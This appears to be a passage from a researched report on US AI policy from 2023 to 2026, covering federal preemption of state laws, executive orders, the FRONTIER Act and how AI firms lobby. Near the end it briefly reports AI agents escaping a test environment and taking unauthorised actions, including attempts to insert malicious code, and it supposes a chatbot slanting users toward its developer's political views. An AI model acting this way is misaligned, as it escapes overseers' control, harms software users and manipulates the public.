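Trump had promised the repeal during his campaign, so the change of president explains it better than quiet lobbying does. The two causes partly overlap, however. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) describes large donations to Trump from technology billionaires who said Biden's AI policies would crush innovation.

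Some of Biden's policies survived. The AI Safety Institute, which tests models, did not depend on the order because the Commerce Department had created it under older powers. The Trump administration later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Rules on the government's own use of AI also largely survived, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) explains. Agencies still had to appoint chief AI officers and test high-impact systems before using them, but the deadline to comply moved from December 2024 to April 2026.

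The main loss was thus mandatory reporting by developers, the part that burdened AI companies most directly. This fits the theory of concentrated interests, but the rules on government use also had the advantage of building on an order from Trump's first term. The threshold of 10^26 operations also survived, in California's law and later in the FRONTIER Act.

### Congress becomes more sceptical

Congress did not write comparable duties into law while Biden's order was in force, and by 2024 some members had become less inclined to. Politico reported that year on a loosely coordinated lobbying campaign led by IBM and Meta. Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, smaller AI companies and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch also took part. They argued that AI was more a business opportunity than an existential danger, and that strict rules would give America's lead in AI to China.

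One of Politico's examples was Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California. In 2023 he said he was "freaked out" by frontier models and called for regulation. A year later, as co-chair of the House task force on AI, he said he would need to know what specific harm a law was meant to prevent. Jay Obernolte, the task force's Republican chair, had spent months talking to IBM and its allies. He called licences for frontier AI "the wrong path" and said more of his colleagues now doubted that advanced AI was so dangerous.

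This sequence does not show that lobbying changed Lieu's mind. His question is reasonable to ask about any bill, and a year without an AI catastrophe might have prompted it anyway. Neither Lieu nor Obernolte became a firm opponent of regulation. In Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025), Lieu says he could accept federal preemption but that state law "can't simply be replaced with nothing". Obernolte later co-wrote the FRONTIER Act. If the campaign influenced them, it may have gained the industry time without permanently changing their views.

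### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The bill was about a thousand pages long and passed by one vote. In June Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for it, said she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted against the bill if she had.

The consumer group Public Citizen counted at least 200 state laws that the moratorium would have blocked, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). The laws ranged from deepfake bans to rules for self-driving vehicles, so frontier safety was only a small part of what the moratorium would have affected.

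The bill used budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority but restricts provisions mainly unrelated to the budget. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore made the moratorium a condition of federal funding. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, states would have had to observe a "temporary pause" on AI regulation to remain eligible for additional broadband money. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, accepted this version.

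By then the clause's opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, objected that it would undermine laws on children's safety and privacy. She and Cruz agreed to shorten the pause to five years and exempt some laws, but the deal collapsed during the final round of voting.

Reconciliation lets senators demand votes on a long series of amendments before they vote on the bill. Blackburn and three colleagues from both parties used this procedure to propose removing the moratorium. On 1 July 2025 the Senate agreed 99 to 1, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed. It then passed the rest of the bill 51 to 50.

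### What the 99–1 vote shows

The moratorium had passed the House as part of a bill that at least one supporter had not fully read. In the Senate, almost nobody voted to keep it when it received a separate recorded vote. This supports the idea that a change is harder to win when it is visible. The comparison is imperfect because the two chambers considered different texts, and opponents had several more weeks to organise before the Senate voted.

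Fewer senators opposed preemption than the result suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the clause, presumably because it had already lost. In September he said the idea was "not at all dead" (quoted in Butler, 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*). Voting for removal also did not commit any senator to supporting safety rules for frontier developers. Blackburn's stated objections, for example, concerned children and privacy.

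The vote also does not show that the wider public was paying attention, because state officials had a strong interest of their own in opposing the moratorium, which would have taken away some of their power. They were already organised, followed federal legislation and could contact senators directly. Preemption of state safety laws is client politics in Wilson's table, but it also harms state governments, so it can turn into a contest between organised interests. This gives state safety laws some protection even when few voters are following the dispute.

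### Executive Order 14365

Later that year, Republican leaders tried to put a moratorium into the annual defence bill, which is another must-pass bill, and failed again. On 11 December 2025 Trump acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365. The text, published as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave tasks to several parts of the government:

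- The Justice Department would set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department would list "onerous" state laws and deny the states that had them part of their federal broadband money.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard that overrides conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.
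- White House advisers would propose a law overriding state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy.

Trump told his advisers to leave child safety laws out of the proposed override, along with most state rules on data centres and on states' own use of AI. He did not exempt frontier safety laws. The exemption for child safety laws addressed one of the objections to the moratorium, but it applied only to the proposed legislation, not to the task force's lawsuits.

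An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Alan Butler, director of the civil liberties group EPIC, argued that the president had no authority to eliminate state laws or ban state AI regulation. According to Broadband Breakfast, the main attempts to override state laws by late November 2026 were the order, a White House legislative framework and a proposed FTC statement. The FTC was due to issue the statement by March but did not vote to seek comments on a draft until July.

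Legal action can influence states before a court rules. The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and the state replaced the act before either case produced a ruling. Colorado's politicians had wanted to revise it since 2024, so the lawsuits were at most one reason among several, but they made the original law harder to keep.

### One national standard

The strongest case for a national standard starts from the fact that a company usually trains a model once and sells it nationwide. A California rule on training or testing models therefore affects customers in every state, although only Californians elected the legislators who wrote it. The gravest risks also cross state borders, and the federal government can assess them using classified intelligence that states generally cannot use. A national law would protect people in states that have no AI law, and developers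 could spend less time reconciling different rules.

A federal law could also be stricter than the state laws it replaces. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes the draft bill that Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan published that June. The draft would have required large frontier developers to get an independent audit every six months and set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. California's law requires no audits and limits the penalty to $1 million per violation. The draft would also have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $300 million over three years. If enough Republicans will accept such duties only in exchange for preemption, a safety advocate could reasonably accept the trade.

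The industry more often complains about a "patchwork" of state laws. CCIA, a technology trade association, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast. These totals are a poor measure of frontier safety regulation, which only a few states have. California's and New York's rules largely match, and California's main duties don't apply to smaller developers. The argument that differing rules burden start-ups is therefore stronger against laws like Colorado's original act.

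Opponents object most strongly to overriding state laws before a federal law exists to replace them. Butler saw little agreement in Congress on what federal AI rules should contain, and no evidence that companies could not comply with existing laws. Preemption would also give the industry less reason to compromise. Companies may accept a federal law to get one set of rules while states keep passing their own, but once Congress has removed the state laws, companies only need to block the federal one.

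Congress could answer this objection by putting the federal duties and the preemption in the same law. Under the June draft, the audit and transparency duties and the broadest preemption would all have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. The shared deadline would prevent preemption from outlasting those duties, but it would not address Doug Fiefia's objection to freezing state rules for three years.

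### The federal safety order of 2026

In spring 2026 the White House prepared an order on the security of frontier models. Officials were worried about Anthropic's Mythos model, which could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The order would have set up a voluntary system for developers to give the government early access to their models. *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, CNN, 2026) reported that one version allowed up to 90 days of access before release, while some companies wanted a shorter period, such as 14 days.

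Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May, hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, Associated Press, 2026).

The Washington Post attributed the decision to last-minute calls from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's adviser on AI. According to Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*, which summarises the Post's account, the three men argued that companies would treat the voluntary system as compulsory for fear of releasing a model without clearance. Sacks also warned that a later administration could abuse the system. Officials replied that the order would not bind a later president anyway.

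Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that Musk and Meta denied the calls had influenced the decision, saying that Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only after he had declined to sign. Neither denial concerned Sacks, who called Trump that morning and derailed the signing, a senior White House official told Politico, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. The evidence that Sacks influenced the decision is therefore stronger than the evidence that Musk or Zuckerberg did, although it comes from unnamed officials.

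The industry was also divided, since OpenAI's chief lobbyist broadly supported the order. Occasional calls like these do not have to appear in the federal lobbying register.

Trump revived the order twelve days later, signing it as Executive Order 14409, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

| | Order 14110, October 2023 | Draft order, May 2026 | Order 14409, June 2026 |
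|---|---|---|---|
| What developers do | Must report training plans, security measures and test results | May give the government early access to models | May give the government early access to models |
| Timing | Continuing reports, including on planned training | Up to 90 days before public release | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Licensing of models | Not part of the reporting duties | Explicitly ruled out | Explicitly ruled out |

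The new order appears weaker than the draft, but the two periods are not directly comparable because trusted partners may receive a model well before the public does. The government could therefore still see a model more than 30 days before public release. PBS noted at the time that it was unclear how much the two versions differed. The draft had never taken effect, so revising it removed no existing protection. The larger change was from compulsory reports in 2023 to voluntary access in 2026.

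Later that month, some executives at frontier developers complained to Politico, in comments relayed by Constantin, that the federal government's unpredictable, ad hoc interventions did more damage than anything Biden had proposed. The government had placed export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of a new OpenAI model. Companies may therefore want a law that makes government action more predictable, but not necessarily a strict one.

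Another draft order would have created a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that work on it had stalled. The voluntary accord of September 2026 also relied on companies to supervise themselves. According to reports cited in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg suggested the accord to Trump at a state dinner and then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House event but did not sign the accord.

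### The FRONTIER Act and its rivals

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, the same week people were learning that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment. The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called the bill the strongest federal regulation of the industry proposed so far. The two had already published an earlier draft in June, so the incident did not prompt the bill, though it brought it more attention.

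That draft was 269 pages long and would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Its drafters split it up, and the Science Committee approved most of the resulting bills in July. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept independent reviews (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

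Preemption was the main obstacle. The bill preserved general laws and protections for children, but many Democrats considered its limits on states' power to impose new duties on developers unacceptable, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*. By contrast, Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, said no national framework could be effective unless Congress dealt with state rules on frontier models.

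Other Democrats offered alternatives that autumn. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs proposed both a federal agency to set standards and an "emergency switch" that would let the government shut down dangerous models. Senator Maria Cantwell called for constant oversight by the government and independent experts, and her framework did not mention preemption. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further with a bill to ban artificial superintelligence.

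On 19 November Trahan outlined a new version of the FRONTIER Act based on "floor preemption", under which federal law overrides only weaker state laws. Politico reported that she would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

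A federal floor would remove the main objection to preemption, but companies would still have to follow stricter state laws, so the industry would lose much of what it hoped to gain. A floor would also require a way to decide which laws are stricter. Suppose a federal law required audits and gave developers 15 days to report an incident, while a state required no audits but allowed only 72 hours. The state's deadline would survive if courts compared the laws provision by provision, but it might not if they compared them as a whole.

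Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in the new Congress, four short of the number normally needed to end debate, and Trump can veto a bill. Democrats therefore need Republican support to pass a federal floor, and Republicans need Democratic votes in the House to pass broader preemption. If neither side gets the votes it needs, state laws remain in force, but companies and the Justice Department can continue to challenge them in court.

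## How AI firms differ from other lobbyists

AI companies lobby legislatures, agencies and the White House much as banks and railways did, but many people who follow AI policy consider them unusual lobbyists because the companies know more than their regulators, governments need them, and their products can write and argue. The companies also disagree with one another in public, and their technology changes quickly. The history of banks, tobacco companies and oil companies is a fair guide to what may happen to AI safety commitments if those industries had the same advantages. Otherwise, the commitments could erode faster or slower than that history suggests.

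### Federal lobbying in scale

AI companies do not yet stand out for how much they spend on lobbying. By POGO's count, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have spent about $37 million on federal lobbying since the start of 2024. They spent roughly half of that in 2026, including $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. The whole oil and gas industry spent about $175 million in 2009 alone, when Congress was considering a climate bill, according to the research group OpenSecrets.

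Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) reports that total spending on AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025. Any such total is approximate, because a company's filing lists the subjects it lobbied on but does not divide the spending among them.

Most of the growth comes from newcomers. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Three years later it spent $2.11 million in a single quarter. Nvidia's spending rose from $640,000 in 2024 to $6 million in 2025, Infobae reports. Meta, by contrast, has long spent heavily and raised its spending only slightly, from $5.1 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $5.9 million in the same quarter of 2026.

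These sums are tiny beside the companies' revenue. CzechCrunch's *OpenAI se topí ve ztrátách, Anthropic mu byznysově utíká* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic therefore spent about $1 on federal lobbying for every $8,000 of revenue, and OpenAI about $1 for every $6,500. Either company could spend several times as much on lobbying with little effect on its finances.

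Even modest sums pay for many lobbyists. Six companies (Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, according to Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day* (2026). That is about three lobbyists for every five members of Congress, though many of these lobbyists also work on other subjects. Anthropic's third-quarter filing, for example, covered children's online safety, chip exports and the electricity costs of data centres. The totals exclude election spending.

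### Control over the evidence

Regulators often have to rely on an AI company to tell them whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. Wei, Ezell and colleagues examined how companies use this and other advantages in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. They showed the experts a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

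| Channel of influence | Interviews | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Shaping which problems officials consider, for example by warning that regulation would help China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Funding research or supplying the computing power for it |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about models and training data, or publicising only favourable ones |
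| Status | 7 | Relying on executives' prestige and dismissing outside experts as out of date |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Shaping what reporters write about AI |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Funding candidates or offering them prestigious invitations |

The experts were more concerned about who frames the questions than about campaign funding. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight over technical details, where officials are at a disadvantage. Culpepper gives a similar explanation for why politicians defer to business on complex subjects.

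Most of the experts did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared weak rules or no rules, and only three interviews dealt with companies using regulation to hold back competitors. The interviews record opinions, and Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Experts might also rank donations higher today, because the interviews took place before AI investors set up large super PACs.

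Tobacco and oil companies also knew things that the public did not. From 1954, American cigarette makers funded research through their own committee while denying that anyone had proved smoking caused cancer. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes found in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023) that 63% to 83% of the projections Exxon's scientists reported from 1977 to 2003 were accurate, although the company publicly stressed how uncertain the science was.

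Independent scientists could study smokers and the climate without a company's permission, but they can test an unreleased AI model only if its developer lets them. Banks also hold private information, but their supervisors have a legal right to examine their books. The federal government has no comparable right to inspect a frontier developer at will. AI companies therefore have more control over the evidence than companies did in the older cases, but part of the reason is legal, and legislators could change it.

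### What companies put in writing

If companies were using their knowledge to overwhelm regulators, their comments on proposed rules should contain a lot of technical evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 40 federal proceedings on AI, including proposed rules and requests for information, run by ten agencies. The researchers started with 13,698 comments, excluded mass campaigns and very short submissions, and analysed the remaining 2,664.

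A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, such as research articles, laws, government documents or websites. Comments of the same length from universities and civil society groups cited more than nine.

| Who commented | Citations compared with a business comment of equal length |
|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times as many |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 times as many |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times as many |
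| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times as many |
| Individuals | 0.6 times as many |

Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Trade associations did not differ reliably from businesses in how much research they cited, but they cited more than three times as many legal sources. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour, in which companies make informal arguments and their associations provide the legal sources.

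Businesses were also no more likely than other commenters to cite their own work. About half of business comments did so at least once. When businesses cited their own research, however, 64% of it had not yet gone through peer review, compared with 39% for universities.

Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that industry can capture regulators through the information in public comments alone. This finding does not contradict the experts' concern about information management, because counting citations does not reveal what a company leaves out. A developer that knows its model failed a safety test can submit a short comment that cites nothing. The business category also includes companies of every kind, so its averages may not describe frontier developers.

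Comments may also matter less than other forms of contact. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the instances where they referred to comments. A company that can meet the officials who draft a rule has less need to persuade them in writing afterwards.

### Governments that need the companies

Governments want investment from AI companies and increasingly use AI themselves. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), says the AI industry raises the same export questions as semiconductors, has data centres that resemble telecoms or power networks, sells to the government as defence contractors do, and faces liability disputes like those over social media.

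The government also needs AI companies' help to address dangers that their models create. In July 2026 it launched Gold Eagle, an initiative in which developers, infrastructure operators and federal agencies share information about software vulnerabilities that advanced models discover, according to CNA's *JPMorgan CEO Dimon leads new cross-industry effort to tackle AI risks*. Officials who rely on a developer's warnings may hesitate to antagonise it.

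Other industries have also benefited from governments' dependence on them. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that all business has a "privileged position" because governments need private companies to invest and employ people. After 2008, the US government rescued large banks because it feared what would follow if they failed. States also depend on tobacco companies, which pay them billions of dollars a year under a 1998 settlement. When an Illinois court ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond in 2003, attorneys general from more than 30 states asked the court to reduce it so that the payments would continue.

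AI companies also depend on the government. In June 2026, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic that took its models offline while the company hurried to negotiate, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The government also delayed OpenAI's latest model, and both companies then reported record lobbying. Part of the rise in spending may therefore be a response to government pressure rather than an attempt to remove an existing safety rule.

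The government is also an important customer and, as an OpenAI lobbyist told the Financial Times, a "public validator" of new technology (PYMNTS, *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC*, 2025). A company that hopes for federal contracts has reason to avoid open conflict with the administration.

Nvidia fared better than Anthropic. In late 2025 it won approval to sell some AI chips to China, and lawmakers dropped limits on such sales from the annual defence bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI lobbying soars in Washington among big firms and upstarts*. This does not prove that Nvidia's lobbying worked, but the two companies' experiences show that a company's importance to national security can bring it either favours or restrictions.

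Dependence probably most clearly affects whom the government consults. While preparing a voluntary framework for frontier models in the summer of 2026, the administration discussed draft rules with Nvidia, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable's *Jamie Dimon Reportedly Wants Banks, Tech Giants, Utilities, And Other Sectors*. The framework was expected to exempt American open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from government testing. That would help companies that release such models, including Meta and Nvidia, but it is unclear from the reports who asked for the exemption.

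### Where the companies disagree

In 2024 and 2025 the main companies and investors took different positions on state laws.

| | SB 1047, California, 2024 | SB 53, California, 2025 | Federal preemption of state AI laws, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Supported it | Opposed it |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Opposed it, and asked the state to accept compliance with EU or federal arrangements instead | Supported it |
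| Google | Opposed it unless amended | Its trade association CCIA objected | Supported it, with light federal rules |
| Meta | Opposed it | Called it a step in the right direction after legislators passed it | Supported it |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed it | Criticised it for regulating how companies develop AI | Supported it |

Preemption offered the companies the most. Although they split over the details of a state law, all but Anthropic asked Congress to override the states.

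The split may also be smaller than public positions suggest. Wei and colleagues note that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private. A company's position is also harder to determine when it stays silent on a bill that its trade association opposes.

Older industries were divided too. In the late 1990s, BP and Shell left the Global Climate Coalition, which fought limits on greenhouse gases, while Exxon stayed. In 2009, Philip Morris supported a law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco. Its main rivals, Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the law, arguing that restrictions on advertising would protect the market leader, and critics called the bill the "Marlboro Protection Act". Health campaigners supported the law because they wanted fewer people to smoke.

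### Bootleggers and Baptists

*Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 paper by the economist Bruce Yandle, describes alliances between groups that support a regulation on moral grounds and groups that profit from it. The title refers to supporters of laws that banned Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the American South. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers profited because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to act, and the bootleggers could offer them money.

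Yandle had expected companies to want less regulation, but after working in the federal government he concluded, as Stigler had, that they often want protection "from competition, from technological change, and from losses" (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day 5093*, 2025). Ballotpedia's *Bootleggers and Baptists* summarises his theory as the claim that regulation tends to emerge and last when moral and economic interests both support it.

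In May 2023 Sam Altman asked a Senate committee to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems. Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism* treats AI regulation as a case of Yandle's problem. Altman's request can be read as self-interested, because OpenAI already had the lawyers and testers to obtain a licence and later entrants would have had to pay for them. It can also be read as sincere, because Altman had warned about the dangers of advanced AI since before OpenAI had a product to protect, and one company cannot bind its rivals without a law.

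OpenAI's later opposition to SB 1047 does not fully fit either reading, because a company that mainly wanted to keep rivals out might have welcomed strict duties on anyone who built an expensive model, while one that mainly wanted safety might have accepted an imperfect state law when Congress was doing nothing. OpenAI said that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. That position is consistent, but it placed little burden on the company when no federal law was close.

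Anthropic's support for SB 53 also has two possible explanations. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which Anthropic already did. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law because this costs them little and forces competitors to catch up. But a company that sincerely fears a race to cut safety spending would also want a law that forces competitors to catch up.

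SB 53 exempts smaller developers from its main duties, which weakens the idea that Anthropic wanted to shut out start-ups. One economist interviewed by Wei and colleagues doubted that regulation could add much of a barrier when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Requiring a licence for every advanced model could be a bigger barrier, because a small developer might have to wait for permission.

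A firm's motives are easier to judge when a rule would cost the firm more than its competitors, or require more than the firm already does. SB 1047 went further than SB 53, and Anthropic asked to weaken its provisions for enforcement before harm occurs. Anthropic later told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not formally endorse it. Most of its rivals did less to support the bill, but one would expect more from a company that put safety legislation above its other interests.

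Accusations of capture can also be self-interested. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies and investors who warn that large AI developers are using safety rules to suppress competition. Andreessen Horowitz, which has made this argument, invests in start-ups that would benefit from lighter rules. Its argument may still be correct, just as a rule that Anthropic profits from may still protect the public.

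Yandle's alliances need not involve deception, since a safety group and a developer can support the same law for different reasons and be open about them. In 2026, for example, OpenAI lobbied for antitrust protection for competitors that exchange information, according to Infobae. Such protection could let developers warn one another about dangerous behaviour in their models, but it could also help them coordinate on prices or product launches. Whatever the company's motive, legislators can reduce that risk by stating exactly which information the exemption covers.

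### Businesses that buy AI

Companies that use AI have begun to lobby separately from those that develop it. On 19 November 2026, FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines launched America's AI Deployer Council (Mills, 2026, *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI*). The council followed the AI Integrators Council of 2025, whose members included Salesforce and Docusign, software companies that build AI into their products.

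John Bailey, an adviser to the new council, complained that developers must report incidents to regulators but need not tell the businesses that use the affected models. A duty to tell them would directly benefit several large companies that already have lobbyists, so it would have better-organised supporters than a rule that benefits only the general public.

The council's members will not always favour stricter rules. Bailey also warned that suddenly shutting down a dangerous model could create new risks for companies that have built it into critical systems. His concern is reasonable, since an airline or bank may need time to switch, but the same risk gives these companies a reason to resist emergency powers. Opposition to shutdowns will probably grow as more businesses depend on a few models.

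Developers and their customers may also disagree about who should have to comply with a rule. One expert told Wei and colleagues that regulatory capture could involve moving duties from developers of general-purpose models to the companies that use them. A hospital or bank can check how it uses a model, but it cannot easily test whether the model deceives its testers. If customers have their own lobby, developers will find it harder to shift these duties without a public argument.

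### AI systems as lobbying tools

Unlike cigarettes or petrol, a language model can write to legislators. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran the first large test of this in 2020, before ChatGPT, and described it in *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023). They sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 US state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, wrote the rest.

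Legislators replied to machine-written emails less often than to human-written ones, but by under two percentage points. This suggests that most offices either could not tell the difference or treated the messages the same way if they could. However, the experiment measured replies, not whether the emails influenced votes. GPT-3 is also far less capable than current models, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

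In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models to test how persuasive the models were. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect on opinions by up to 51%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The participants were members of the public, so the study cannot show how a legislator or an agency lawyer would respond.

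Interest groups already use AI in campaigns. In 2025 the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles region received more than 20,000 comments against a plan to phase out gas heaters, and its board rejected the plan by seven votes to five. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that a consultant had organised comments through CiviClick, a platform that advertises its use of AI. When staff contacted a few of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written the comments. Local industry and many real residents also opposed the plan, so it is unclear whether the comments changed the outcome.

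Campaigns can fake public participation without advanced AI. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on a 2017 federal proposal about internet regulation were fake, and that a campaign funded by broadband companies had produced 8.5 million of them. Language models mainly make such campaigns harder to detect, because they can vary the wording of thousands of letters that would otherwise be identical.

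Technology companies have also used their own products to lobby. In March 2024 TikTok showed its users a message urging them to call Congress about a bill that could ban the app. The calls overwhelmed some offices, and the House committee considering the bill approved it that day by 50 votes to none. An AI developer could lobby less visibly by training its chatbot to favour the company's view of a bill when users ask about it. This practice has not been documented, but it has no close equivalent in banking, tobacco or oil.

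### Who gains from cheaper lobbying

Cheap AI-written letters alone are not enough to organise diffuse groups, even though the cost of taking part is what keeps these groups unorganised. In the earlier example, a household has $15 a year at stake. If one letter raises the chance that the safety rule survives by one in a million, sending it is worth $0.000015 to the household. Even if an AI system writes the letter for one cent, the letter costs more than 600 times the household's expected gain.

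People who write to legislators must therefore have other reasons, such as duty or anger. AI can help them by finding the right bill and explaining it, but it does not stop free riding.

Small advocacy groups may gain more from AI than large companies do. Better Markets influenced the rules on derivatives because it could write detailed comments that regulators took seriously. A group with five employees could now use AI to compare versions of a bill, search thousands of filings and draft amendments. Large companies can do the same, but they already pay people to do this work, which small groups could not afford.

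The effect on lobbying also depends on how officials respond.

| Assumption | Who is likely to gain |
|---|---|
| Officials count letters without checking who sent them | Whoever pays for the largest campaign, usually an industry |
| Officials stop trusting letters and comments | Companies, which still have meetings, staff and donations |
| Officials check that senders are real | Diffuse groups with many genuine supporters |
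| AI makes reliable expert analysis cheap for everyone | Small advocacy groups and understaffed legislators |
| Developers keep their most capable systems for themselves | AI companies |

The second assumption is the most worrying for people without lobbyists. A handwritten letter used to show a legislator that somebody cared enough to spend an hour on it. When letters take no effort to produce, they no longer show this, and officials have reason to rely more on people they already know. Federal agencies may be close to this point, since Tran and colleagues excluded mass campaigns partly because earlier research had found that such campaigns have little measurable influence on final rules.

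### Progress that weakens an unchanged rule

Rules for other industries have also lost effect as technology changed. Electronic cigarettes reached the US market around 2007, but the FDA's general tobacco rules did not cover them until 2016. Oil companies moved into deep water faster than regulators developed the expertise to supervise them, as the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill concluded in 2011. Banks and fund managers have repeatedly designed products that fell outside existing regulatory definitions.

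Drift can happen faster in AI than in other industries. Laws with a computation threshold can drift as training becomes more efficient. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with an uncertainty range of five to 14 months.

If a model needs C operations today and the requirement halves every h months, then after t months a similar model needs:

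C × 2^(−t/h)

California's law took effect in January 2026 with the same threshold of 10^26 operations as President Biden's order, issued 27 months earlier. If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability halves every eight months, a model that needed 10^26 operations when Biden issued the order would need about 10^25, a tenth of the threshold, when the law took effect. It would need about a quarter of the threshold at the slowest rate in the range and about a fortieth at the fastest.

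The calculation assumes that the earlier trend continued after 2023. It also uses performance at predicting text as a measure of danger, which it is not. Spending on training has also risen, so the largest models may still easily exceed the threshold. This drift mainly affects developers who reproduce earlier top models at lower cost. A law may therefore cover more models each year and still miss a growing number that would have caused concern when legislators wrote it.

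A rule can also become outdated because it applies at the wrong moment. Executive Order 14409 offers the government access to models before their developers release them to trusted partners. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, warned in August 2026 that harm can come from agents "operating in an internal research or privileged-access setting". Asianet Newsable reported that the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in a controlled test with safeguards switched off, including attempts to insert malicious code into an open-source project. If an inspection is tied to a model's release, such an incident may happen before the inspection does.

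Companies that benefit when rules fall out of date only have to prevent an update. They also tend to be the first to learn that a threshold or definition is outdated, because their own engineers developed the technology that outdated it.

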